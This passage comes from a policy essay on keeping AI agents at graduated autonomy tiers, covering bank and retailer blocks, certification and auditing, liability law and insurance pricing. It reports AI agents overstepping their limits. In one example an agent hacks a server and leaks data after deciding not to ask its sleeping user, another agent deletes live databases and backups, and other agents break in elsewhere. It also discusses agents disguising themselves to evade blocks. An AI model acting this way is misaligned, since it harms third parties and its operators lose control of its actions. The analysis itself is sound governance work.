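Both motives probably matter, and a read-only limit serves both equally well, so a bank's next step will be better evidence of its motives. JPMorgan has set no timeline for letting outside agents act in accounts, and a low tier is a permanent cap if there is no rule for promoting agents out of it.

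A bank concerned only with safety could let a tested agent prepare a payment, then ask the customer to confirm it in the bank's own app. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports a similar view from Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, who says a human should stay involved when money leaves an account. Moving savings to an account with a higher interest rate would be no more dangerous than paying a bill of the same size to a new payee. If a bank allowed the bill payment but blocked the savings transfer, its motive would almost certainly be commercial.

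### Retailers that block shopping agents

Amazon's decision to block Meta's Muse is harder to explain by the agent's autonomy tier. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that Muse asks its user to confirm sensitive actions and that a second agent must approve anything it sends online. Amazon objected that Meta had not sought permission, that Muse did not identify itself and that it appeared to capture customers' login details. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* reports Meta's reply that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them.

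A shop can reasonably require agents to identify themselves, since it can't investigate an agent's mistakes if it can't tell the agent from the customer. Amazon says its own agent, which buys from other companies' sites, identifies itself and lets brands opt out. But by offering that agent, Amazon also competes with the agents it blocks.

Amazon would lose other business if agents did the shopping. Perplexity, which Amazon sued over a similar agent, says Amazon is protecting its advertising, because an agent doesn't look at adverts. The Business Times' *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies* argues more broadly that firms profit from customers who forget to cancel subscriptions or look for discounts. An agent that never forgets would reduce those profits, however safely it worked.

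The courts have so far given Amazon only limited help. In March 2026, a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's site, but an appeals court overturned the order in August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that the appeals court thought Perplexity's users, rather than Perplexity, had accessed the site, so the company had probably not broken the federal computer-hacking law. The court also said a ban would "impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The case continues, and Amazon may still be able to sue over breaches of its terms of use. It can also use technical blocks, as it did with Muse a month after the appeals ruling.

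Retailers' blocks show that a counterparty can shut out an agent, but they don't yet encourage anyone to keep to autonomy tiers. If Amazon excludes careful and careless agents alike, developers gain nothing by being careful.

### How firms could get round a standard

A firm may look for an auditor who will pass it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that letting developers choose their own auditors creates a conflict of interest, since an auditor who is too strict will lose clients. The same problem could affect proposals in which the state licenses several private bodies and lets them compete to certify developers. AIUC-1 already has competing auditors. Schellman assesses firms against it, and so does BSI, the British standards body (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

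Even moderately lax auditing can make a standard ineffective. In the example of the two retailers at s = 0.2, a firm that skips tiers bears 6 in harm and gains 10 in business (g). If buyers who control 60% of that business insist on a certificate, and auditors catch every skip, g falls to 4 and both retailers keep their tiers. If auditors pass half of the firms that skip, g is 7 on average, and firms again gain more than they lose by skipping. If a firm that fails can try a second auditor with the same odds, average g rises to 8.5.

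A state agency or the standard's publisher could assign auditors instead of letting firms choose them. It could also publish every failed audit and plant known faults in test agents to see which auditors miss them. These measures would cost money, but they would remove most of the benefit of shopping around for a lenient auditor.

Standards also go out of date quickly. AIUC updates AIUC-1 every quarter, whereas the leading language model has recently changed about every seven weeks. If each new model voids the certificate, firms will spend much of their time without a valid one, but a certificate that stays valid may no longer describe the agent accurately.

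Certifying the limits on an agent separately from the model would reduce this problem. For example, a rule that a person must approve any refund above $500 is as easy to check with next year's model as with this year's. After a model change, the maximum damage from each action would still be known, but the evidence for promoting the agent to a higher autonomy tier would expire, because the certificate would not cover how often the new model makes mistakes.

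Some firms will operate from places with no rules. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by covering foreign developers and deployers if people in the EU use their systems' output. A bank's access rule is simpler because an agent anywhere in the world needs the bank's permission to use an account there openly.

Open-source agents are harder to certify. A project such as OpenClaw may have no company to submit an autonomy case, and anyone can alter a certified version. The firm that deploys the agent could apply for the certificate instead, since it chooses the permissions. A retailer might do so to win large customers, but a hobbyist who gives an agent his bank password would have no such reason to apply.

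Blocking also gives developers a reason to disguise their agents. Amazon's terms require an agent to mark its web requests with a line of text, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. This makes compliant agents easy to block, but an agent that imitates an ordinary browser may get through. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that would signal when an agent is acting for a customer, but developers will have little reason to adopt it unless agents that identify themselves get better access.

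Finally, established companies could use tiers to keep out new ones. Certification need not be a serious obstacle, since CompliancePoint estimates that a firm with AI governance already in place may need only five to ten weeks. Requiring a long service record is a bigger obstacle. If a bank demanded 3,000 clean transactions at that bank before admitting an agent, no new agent could qualify. The bank could instead accept simulated transactions or a record earned elsewhere, as regulators did for new aircraft.

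The greater danger is a gatekeeper that competes with the agents it judges. It should at least publish its criteria and apply them to its own agents. An outside body could go further and set the terms of access. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is revising a rule on customers' right to share their bank data, after a court blocked enforcement of the 2024 version. According to the National Law Review, the new rule will probably influence whether banks must admit agents through a controlled connection and whether they can charge for it. A right of access with narrow permissions would preserve most of the safety benefit and make it harder for banks to exclude competitors. High fees could still keep out small developers, even those with reliable agents.

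## Liability for harm done by an agent

Liability makes a firm pay for harm its agent has done, which raises s, the share of the harm that the firm bears. It applies after the harm, whereas a bank can refuse an agent before it acts.

Liability raises s more when more of the harm leads to a payment. Suppose victims can trace 80% of the harm to the firm, sue over half of that, and win full compensation in 75% of those cases. Then s is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.3, just below the one third needed for a firm in the two-retailer game to keep its tiers. If a new rule of evidence raised the success rate to 90%, s would rise to 0.36 and the firm would keep its tiers.

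### One deletion, three kinds of claim

Suppose a photo-storage company tells its agent to remove duplicate files, and the agent permanently deletes two customers' libraries. A wedding photographer has to refund $30,000 to couples whose pictures she had not yet delivered. A family pays a specialist $500 to recover some holiday pictures. The company paid the agent's vendor $12,000 over the past year.

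The company will probably recover nothing from the vendor under their contract. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, as summarised in ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap*, neither side is liable to the other for consequential losses such as lost profits or data, and total liability is capped at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Even if a court treated the loss as direct, the company could claim no more than $12,000. ConductAtlas counts similar caps on 285 of the 352 platforms it tracks. Another large AI provider now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

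The two customers' contracts with the storage company may also cap its liability. If the cap limits each claim to a $120 annual fee, the photographer bears at least $29,880 of her loss. A court might refuse to enforce the cap, especially against a consumer such as the family.

The photographer could also sue for negligence. According to Keith (2026), in *Panel*, such a claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury and a causal link between the failure and the injury. She could argue that the company was careless to let an agent delete files permanently without a backup or a person's approval, but the company's liability cap may cover this claim too. She could instead sue the vendor, whose contract does not bind her because she never signed it. She would have to show that the vendor owed her a duty of care even though they had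 no contract, and many American courts do not award damages for purely financial losses in such cases.

Under strict product liability, a victim has to prove that a defective product caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), its revised Product Liability Directive, applies this rule to software. If the agent was defective, the family could claim its $500 from the vendor, and no contract could exclude the claim. The photographer would get nothing under the directive, which does not cover data used for professional purposes.

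So the larger loss is the most likely to be left for the victim to bear. The company and the vendor could both have prevented the deletion, but if both caps hold, neither has much financial reason to prevent another, beyond the risk of losing customers.

### How industry custom affects negligence

To decide whether a firm took reasonable precautions, a court often looks at what similar firms do. A photo company that lets its agent permanently delete files without approval looks careless if most photo companies require approval, but normal if most don't.

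The table shows what could follow if a firm pays for 60% of the harm when a court finds it careless, and if the chance of that finding equals the share of its rivals that keep their tiers. As before, skipping tiers is worth 10 in business and causes expected harm of 30.

| Rivals that keep their tiers | Share of harm borne under negligence | The firm's best choice | Share borne under strict liability |
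|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.54 | Keep its tiers | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.36 | Keep its tiers | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.30 | Skip | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.12 | Skip | 0.60 |

In this example, if more than about 56% of firms in an industry keep their tiers, the industry will stay careful. Below that level, more and more firms will skip them. A few reckless entrants could push an industry below the threshold, and the law would then stop protecting the tiers just as firms began to abandon them.

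Real courts are less bound by custom than this. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but an American appeals court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could apply the same reasoning to an industry that lets agents delete files without backups.

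The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later proposed a test under which a firm is careless if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented, whatever the custom in its industry. If a tier costs 5 in reviewers' time and prevents expected harm of 30, skipping it is careless however many rivals do the same. The 10 in business that the firm might lose to a rival shouldn't count toward the tier's cost, because the rival gains it.

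The test requires figures, but few firms publish how often their agents fail. Without those figures, a lawyer will find it easier to prove what other firms do. A developer who ran an agent in bypass mode could point out that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in that mode. The other side could answer that Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments.

Accidents also raise the standard again. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* notes that as break-ins by autonomous agents become more frequent, victims will find it easier to argue that the break-ins were foreseeable. An industry that skips tiers would therefore create some of the evidence for holding it liable. I expect this effect to be strongest for dramatic failures that reach the news, and weak for wrong decisions that nobody reports.

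### What strict liability costs

Strict liability avoids the problem of custom because a firm pays for the harm its agent does regardless of what its rivals do. It also lets a firm drop a useless tier without paying more, since dropping it causes no extra harm. Under negligence, the firm might keep that tier only because dropping it would look careless.

The main drawback of strict liability is that firms also pay for accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented. Suppose the photo company keeps every tier, but its agent still causes expected harm of 10 a year. The company earns 8 from the agent, and customers gain 15 in better service. Under strict liability, the company loses 2 and withdraws the agent unless it can raise its prices, even though keeping the agent would produce a net gain of 13. Under negligence, the company pays nothing for the harm and keeps the agent.

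This can also count in favour of strict liability. If customers gained nothing from the agent, its harm of 10 would exceed its total value of 8, and the company ought to withdraw it, but a negligence rule would give the company no reason to do so.

Victims may also take less care if someone else always pays. The photographer could have kept her own copies at little cost. The European directive deals with this by letting courts reduce an award when the injured person was also at fault.

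The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) does not make liability completely strict, because the claimant must normally prove that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Industry custom could affect this test if the public came to expect that agents sometimes delete things, but courts can decide that people are entitled to more safety than they usually get. Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The directive's recitals, or explanatory notes, tie this defence to the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a vendor can't rely on what its competitors knew.

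### The rules in California and Europe

Under California's Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill AB 316 added the section, which has been in effect since 1 January 2026. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow.

AB 316 still matters for tiers, because if autonomy were a defence, a firm could reduce its liability by giving its agent more authority. But a victim still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. AB 316 therefore prevents s from falling as autonomy rises, but does little to increase s.

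The European directive does more for the victims it covers. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this date from 9 December. Once a claimant has shown a plausible case, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the vendor refuses. If an AI system's technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, was likely.

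A vendor also remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce. If an update moved every customer's agent to a higher tier and this made the product unsafe, the vendor could not defend itself by arguing that the product was safe when sold.

The directive does not cover much of the harm that business agents do. It compensates only individuals, for death, injury, damaged property and lost private data. A customer whose account the refund agent wrongly closes suffers a purely financial loss and must rely on contract or other national law. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could include a hobby project such as OpenClaw. But a firm that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

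A second European law, the proposed AI Liability Directive, would have helped some of these other victims by letting courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that a provider's fault had caused the damage. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* reports that the Commission thought governments were unlikely to agree on it. The photographer would therefore have to prove negligence under the ordinary rules of her own country.

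### What courts have decided

The best-known decision concerns a chatbot that could only answer questions. In November 2022, after Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could book a full-price flight and claim a reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

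The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The decision was based on negligence, so it does not make firms liable for every software error. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so a firm that produced a clear disclaimer might do better.

In August, a US appeals court ruling on Amazon's case against Perplexity treated the user as the one accessing Amazon's site. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that this depended on how the agent worked. The agent sent screenshots from the user's browser to Perplexity and received instructions back, so Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The court called the agent "a tool, not a person", according to Mondaq's *Who’s Really At The Keyboard?* (2026).

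The court limited its decision to the facts before it. But if other courts follow it, a vendor could reduce its liability for unauthorised access by running its agent through the customer's browser. The risk would move to users, who rarely know how an agent connects to a site and can do little to make it safer.

Courts have allowed some claims against vendors to proceed. A federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applicants, on the theory that the company acted as the employers' agent. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida court let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead in 2025. Neither ruling decided whether the company was liable.

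A non-profit and Florida's attorney general each sued OpenAI after its agents' break-ins in 2026. Hugging Face, the best-known victim, does not plan to sue. In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that could make companies that build or run AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking by those agents. Neither the suits nor the bill has yet settled who pays when an ordinary business agent deletes a customer's data.

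### Harms too large to pay for

A firm can't pay more than it owns, which changes how negligence and strict liability compare. Suppose a loss of 3,000 has a 1% annual chance if a firm keeps its tiers and a 2% chance if it skips them. The firm has assets of 600, and skipping is again worth 10 in business.

Under strict liability, the firm expects to pay 6 a year with its tiers and 12 without them. Skipping the tiers adds only 6 to its expected liability, so it skips them. Under negligence, if courts judge correctly, it expects to pay nothing with its tiers and 12 without them, so it keeps them. Negligence gives this firm a stronger incentive because keeping the tiers removes its whole liability. The economist Steven Shavell analysed firms in this position in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). With assets of only 300, the firm would skip the tiers under either rule.

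Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes making such firms pay before a disaster happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. He would also treat some advanced AI development as abnormally dangerous and therefore subject to strict liability.

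Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of deleting a firm's whole customer database, which would cause 3,000 in harm. Suppose also that near misses, in which the agent deletes one customer's records but could as easily have deleted them all, are 20 times as common, so that one happens about every five years. Adding 150 to the award for each near miss would cost the firm an average of 30 a year, the same as the expected harm from the full deletion. Even a firm with assets of 300 could pay each award.

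The proposal requires a change in the law, because courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. It also works only if victims learn about the near misses, which gives firms another reason to hide them. And some disasters may happen without a near miss first.

The European directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent firms. Such schemes would help victims but would not make firms more careful unless firms with riskier agents paid more into them.

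### Harms that are small or hard to trace

Liability is also weak when an agent does a little harm to many people. If the retailer's agent wrongly refuses 10,000 refunds of $20, customers lose $200,000, but few will sue over $20. If only 2% recover their money, the retailer bears 2% of the harm. Moffatt pursued a claim of C$880 through months of emails and a tribunal, which most people would not do. Group claims and consumer regulators can raise that share, but only if someone notices the pattern.

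Harm is harder to trace when more companies contribute to an agent. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* describes an example from a discussion paper by a working group that Singapore's media regulator convened. A woman tells her assistant agent to book a class at midnight. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it and leaks other people's personal information. Its reasoning log shows that it would normally have asked her first but decided not to because she was asleep.

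An approval tier would have prevented the leak, though the user might have missed the class. The people whose data leaked have no contract with anyone who could have imposed that tier. The company that built the model doesn't know who they are, and the user did not tell the agent to hack anything. The log of what happened belongs to someone else, so disclosure rules may affect the victims as much as the choice between negligence and strict liability.

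### Users who chose bypass mode

If a developer turns off approval prompts and the agent deletes the developer's files, he will have trouble holding the vendor liable. California's general negligence rule makes an exception for people who bring an injury on themselves through a lack of ordinary care, and the European directive lets courts reduce his award. This seems fair when he knew the risk and nobody else was hurt.

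The outcome is different if the files belong to his employer's customers. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* explains that under American agency law, settings and permission toggles can be evidence that someone authorised an agent's actions, as can repeatedly letting it do a certain type of task. A firm whose staff use bypass mode may therefore find it harder to deny responsibility for what the agent did. The customers did not choose the setting and should not lose compensation because of it.

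The vendor might still be partly liable for offering a dangerous setting. Under the European rules, a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, and courts must consider foreseeable misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI both know that frustrated users turn off their checks, so they would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. It is much less certain that a clearly labelled option counts as a defect. A vendor's best defence would be a safer alternative that is nearly as convenient, which automated approval checks are meant to provide.

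### The approver who catches little

Negligence law can favor a firm that keeps a human approver, even if the approver prevents almost no harm. Judges and juries understand an employee's approval and may see it as reasonable care. They are less familiar with automated checks, and if one fails, they may think the firm chose to leave a machine unsupervised.

The table combines the catch rates from Anthropic's tester study with invented chances that a court will make the firm pay. Without any check, the expected harm is 30.

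| Check | Harm left | Chance of paying under negligence | Expected payment under negligence | Payment under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human who stops 13.6% of dangerous commands | 25.9 | 10% | 2.6 | 25.9 |
| Automated check that stops 89% | 3.3 | 90% | 3.0 | 3.3 |

Under negligence, the firm pays slightly less with the human approver than with the automated check, even though the human approver allows nearly eight times as much harm. Under strict liability, the firm has a strong reason to choose the automated check. Real courts may not treat the two safeguards this differently, but the firm's belief that they might is enough to influence its choice.

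Vendors may also have an incentive to keep an approval prompt that nobody reads, because it could shift blame to the user. California's law still lets a defendant present evidence that someone else was at fault, so a vendor could point to the user who clicked "approve". The European recitals are less favourable to this argument. Their example of foreseeable misuse is a machine operator who loses concentration, which closely resembles a user approving the fiftieth command of the day.

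Better evidence would reduce the problem. If a victim's lawyer could obtain the approval logs, a court would see that the employee approved each request in two seconds, or missed nearly every planted error. A firm that expected this would gain less from having an employee who approves requests in name only.

### Which tiers liability is likely to protect

Liability should work best when an action can do serious, visible harm to an identifiable person who can prove the cause, and when the firm can afford to pay for that harm. Examples include permanent deletions, large payments from customers' accounts and the operation of equipment that could injure someone. A firm might reduce the same risk more cheaply with backups or narrower permissions than by requiring approval for these actions. If those measures prevent as much harm, dropping the approval is efficient.

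Liability will probably do little to keep companies reviewing finished software, because defects may appear years later and contracts often limit the customer's claim. It also will not do much to keep them reviewing small refunds and routine account decisions, unless a regulator or a group claim combines many cases.

Liability is less certain to protect the testing period before a promotion. If a firm's own rules require 299 clean tasks and it promotes the agent after 50, a court may treat the breach as evidence of carelessness, but a rival that never wrote any rules would leave no such evidence. A negligence claim could therefore be easier to win against a firm that adopted graduated autonomy and broke its own rules than against one that granted full autonomy from the start, unless courts also ask why the second firm had no scheme.

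## Insurance and the price of autonomy

A firm that skips a tier saves money immediately, while a lawsuit over any resulting harm may come years later or never. If insurers set premiums by risk, a firm whose agent acts without approval pays for that risk this year through a higher premium, even if nothing goes wrong.

### A premium for each tier

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, calculate the price of cover as

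premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × tail loss,

where the tail loss is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The loading θ pays for the insurer's costs and profit, and λ sets how much the insurer charges for the money it must hold in reserve for bad years.

The table applies this rule to an invented business agent, with θ = 0.3 and λ = 0.1. At full autonomy, nothing goes wrong in 19 years out of 20, and the firm loses $400,000 in the other year. Its expected loss is therefore $20,000 a year. If a person approves every action, the loss in a bad year falls to $40,000, but the approvals cost $45,000 a year.

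| Tier | Expected loss | Tail loss | Premium | Cost of approvals | Total cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | $2,000 | $40,000 | $6,600 | $45,000 | $51,600 |
| A person approves irreversible actions only | $4,000 | $80,000 | $13,200 | $5,000 | $18,200 |
| Full autonomy | $20,000 | $400,000 | $66,000 | None | $66,000 |

Under the risk-rated premium, a firm choosing between full autonomy and approving every action would keep the approvals and save $14,400. Under a flat premium, it would pay the insurer the same at either tier, so dropping the approvals would save $45,000. The risk-rated premium also gives the firm a reason to look for the cheapest safe arrangement, which here is to approve only the irreversible actions.

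This rule can lead a firm to keep an inefficient tier. Approving every action costs $45,000 and prevents only $18,000 of expected loss. The firm keeps the tier because of the charge for bad years, which accounts for $36,000 of the $59,400 difference between the two premiums. Some such charge is reasonable, since the insurer has to hold money in reserve and a $400,000 loss could close a small firm. But if an insurer sets λ too high, its customers will keep tiers they should drop. Approving only irreversible actions costs $5,000 and prevents $16,000 of expected loss, so it is worthwhile even without the charge.

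The example also assumes that the firm is liable for all the harm. An insurer doesn't charge for claims that nobody can bring. If the firm were liable for only half of the harm, both premiums would halve, the difference between them would fall to $29,700, and the firm would stop approving every action. It would keep approving every action only if it were liable for more than about 76% of the harm, so insurance can't make up for weak liability. Insurance also doesn't remove the reward for taking business from a rival. Even with full liability, a firm that approves every action would switch to full autonomy if that brought in more than $14,400 of extra profit.

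### Pricing an agent from its actions

An agent that is harmless in a test system can be ruinous in a bank's payment system, so Xu and colleagues price each task separately, using the customer, the type of work and the log of what the agent did. They give each action an irreversibility score, such as 0 for reading a file, 0.8 for sending an email and 1 for a permanent deletion. They multiply this score by a combination of other factors, such as how much the action affects, so an action that only reads adds no risk.

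In one worked example, a coding agent repairs a program that reads dates, then runs it on a live database. Eight of its ten actions change nothing. The ninth overwrites live records without a trial run, and the estimated chance of a loss rises from about 6% to about 23%. Under one choice of loading and weight, the premium for this task alone is $12,324. The software could use the same calculation to decide to stop before the ninth action and ask a person.

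Xu and colleagues first tested their method on 25,000 simulated tasks. A flat price differed from the correct one by $17,700 on average, compared with $569 for a price that used the log. Under the flat price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000.

They then used 1,000 real logs from coding agents to test when a person should step in. Calling for human review only when it would save more than it cost led to reviews in 18.8% of tasks and cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. Following the advice of a panel of AI reviewers gave about the same protection but required human review in 51.3% of tasks. Accurate pricing alone prevented no losses, because it reduces harm only if it leads the firm or its software to act differently.

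These results depend heavily on simulation. In the first test, the researchers' program chose a true chance of failure for each task, generated a log from it, and then checked how well the log revealed that chance. As expected, it did so very well. On 5,000 real coding logs, the risk score ranked a failed run above a successful one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even for the real logs, the researchers used their own rules to assign losses, because no insurer has yet built up a history of settled claims for AI agents. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels produced by the rules, which supports the rules' logic but not the dollar amounts. Xu and colleagues present the results as evidence about which pricing method works better, not as final prices.

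Their simulations also suggest that real premiums would have to be much higher than those in the table. With λ at 0.3 and no outside capital, premiums covered the insurer's claims and costs only 23.8% of the time. Raising λ to 1 increased this to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover. With λ at 1, insuring full autonomy in the example would cost $426,000 a year, which is more than the loss in a bad year, so no sensible firm would buy the policy.

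### Can anyone insure a general-purpose agent?

Xu and colleagues claim that an insurer can price an agent only if it has a defined role, with a fixed type of task, bounded permissions and a record of comparable work. They prove that the number of past tasks an insurer needs grows with the number of features that describe a task. A defined role limits those features because it limits the tools the agent can use and the length of its logs. An unrestricted agent has no such limit. An insurer could still compress its logs into a few numbers, but then a claims adjuster could not check why a task had its price, and the customer would not know which activities the policy covered.

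If insurers covered only agents with defined roles, companies would have more reason to use autonomy tiers. A refund agent that can pay up to $500 has a defined role, but an agent with full access to the retailer's systems does not, so the retailer would have to restrict it before anyone would insure it.

However, the proof concerns pricing from past data, and insurers have covered risks with very little such data. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, and a later study found this roughly right. A government report of the time had estimated one in 20,000. Insurers can also cover a risk they understand poorly by capping what they will pay. The claim is therefore better read as a reason to expect high prices and low coverage limits for general-purpose agents than as proof that nobody can insure them.

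*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) goes further and describes a system that prices each action before it runs. The agent has a reserve budget, and every risky action uses part of it. If the budget can't cover an action, the software substitutes a safer one. For a large refund, it prepares a draft and waits for a person's approval. The contract fixes what counts as a large refund, and the limit does not rise with the budget, so a firm can't avoid the approval rule by setting aside more money.

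Chen tried this on a database, a refund service, and recorded tasks from retail and airline customer service. The reserve needed to release half of the agents' authority varied 22-fold among the four. In a live test with three AI models, the system prevented all losses at a low budget, but some models kept proposing more actions after a refusal than others did. An insurer might therefore have to charge different prices for two models that do the same job under the same limits. Such a budget would work as a tier that adjusts itself, though Chen has shown only that the mechanism runs and has yet to show that its prices match real losses.

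### The blueprint for an insurance market

Trout and colleagues set out what insurers would need to cover agents on a large scale. The lead author works for AIUC, which sells this kind of insurance, though contributors also came from universities, large insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI. The plan has eight parts, including a shared database of incidents, standard contracts, and teams that can contain a failing agent. Trout and colleagues think firms could buy cover worth billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry builds the parts together.

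Their pricing method starts from the likely frequency of failures, their likely cost, and how much the firm uses its agents, then adjusts for the system's design and sector. Because AI changes faster than claims accumulate, they would estimate failure frequency from tests of the current agent. Underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, would ask whether an agent recommends actions or carries them out, how much human oversight it has, and ideally how often people override it. The answers would come close to identifying the agent's tier. Vendors could later supply usage data showing whether approval steps work as the firm promised.

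The cited discounts from other industries are much smaller than the difference in the table. Cyber insurers have offered up to 25% off for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections. In the example, 25% off the $66,000 premium saves $16,500 and 40% saves $26,400. Neither discount would cover $45,000 of approvals, but either would cover the $5,000 needed to approve irreversible actions. Ordinary discounts are therefore likely to protect only cheap, narrow tiers, which are mostly the ones worth protecting.

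### What insurers covered by the end of 2026

Most cover for agents in 2026 was silent coverage, meaning that an older policy covered AI losses only because it did not exclude them. Trout and colleagues cite a March estimate that silent coverage made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents. An insurer that has not asked about agents can't charge more for an autonomous one, so silent coverage works like the flat premium in the example.

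Insurers have begun to remove it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American policies, published three optional exclusions for general liability insurance. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes their scope:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI.
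- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 applies the exclusion to cover for products and completed work.

The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Wording this broad could backfire, according to National Law Review. It might cover predictive text and old clinical software, so a customer could argue that the exclusion is ambiguous, and courts interpret ambiguous terms against the insurer.

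These exclusions treat a program that drafts emails the same as an agent that pays refunds unsupervised, so they don't directly reward a firm for choosing a low autonomy tier. They do make a firm with plenty of assets bear its own losses, which should make it more careful. A firm with few assets may take the risk anyway, which would leave its victims less money to claim.

Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that most cyber insurers were clarifying how their policies apply to AI rather than excluding it. Some were discussing exclusions for a failure that hits many customers at once, and for costly decisions by an agent working as designed.

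The second of these matters more for tiers. A typical cyber policy covers losses from unauthorized access, but a fully autonomous agent is already authorized. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live databases and backups in nine seconds, using credentials that allowed it to do so. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* argues that such a loss may not trigger a cyber policy, and that cover becomes less likely as an agent's autonomy increases. According to the article, a firm with $5 million of cyber cover may have only $500,000 that applies to AI. A firm that knew this would have good reason to keep its agent at a lower tier, but many firms will find out only when they make a claim.

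A firm harmed by an AI agent may have better insurance cover than the firm that runs the agent. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by a British law firm, explains that a victim's cyber policy will usually cover a break-in whether a person or a program carried it out. The operator's cyber policy won't automatically cover an attack by its agent on someone else. The victim's insurer may then pay for harm that resulted from the operator skipping a tier. Unless that insurer recovers the money from the operator, the operator's premium will not reflect the harm.

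A few insurers sell policies written for AI, with limits of up to $50 million according to Trout and colleagues. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, insured them in 2026 after they were certified under AIUC-1. That standard doesn't set an autonomy tier, so an insurer that wanted to price by tier would also need to know what each agent may do without approval.

The insurer Cowbell has announced an AI liability policy that will be available to small and medium-sized American businesses from 1 January 2027. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), the policy's definition of an "AI Incident" includes an agent exceeding its authorised scope or acting without required approval. The policy may cover money lost through unapproved actions, the cost of containing the agent and claims by third parties.

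This wording gives a firm some reason to write approval rules. If the retailer requires approval for refunds above $500 and its agent refunds $5,000 without it, the retailer can point to a clear breach. If the retailer has given the agent full autonomy, the agent has broken no approval rule, and the retailer must show that the payment fits another part of the definition, such as an unsafe output. But a firm could write a strict rule, leave the agent technically able to break it, and rely on the insurer when that happens. Cowbell could prevent this by requiring separate software to enforce the rule.

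*Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that Cowbell will sell the policy on a "non-admitted" basis. In the United States, this generally means that state regulators have not approved the policy's prices and wording, and that state guarantee funds won't pay claims if the insurer fails. Cowbell can therefore adjust the policy quickly as agents change, but its customers have less protection.

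### Where the incentive can fail

Insurance can make a firm less careful because someone else pays for its mistakes, a problem known as moral hazard. Suppose the firm in the example pays $6,600 for cover after promising that a person will approve every action, then turns the approvals off the next day. The firm saves $45,000 a year, while the insurer's expected payments rise from $2,000 to $20,000.

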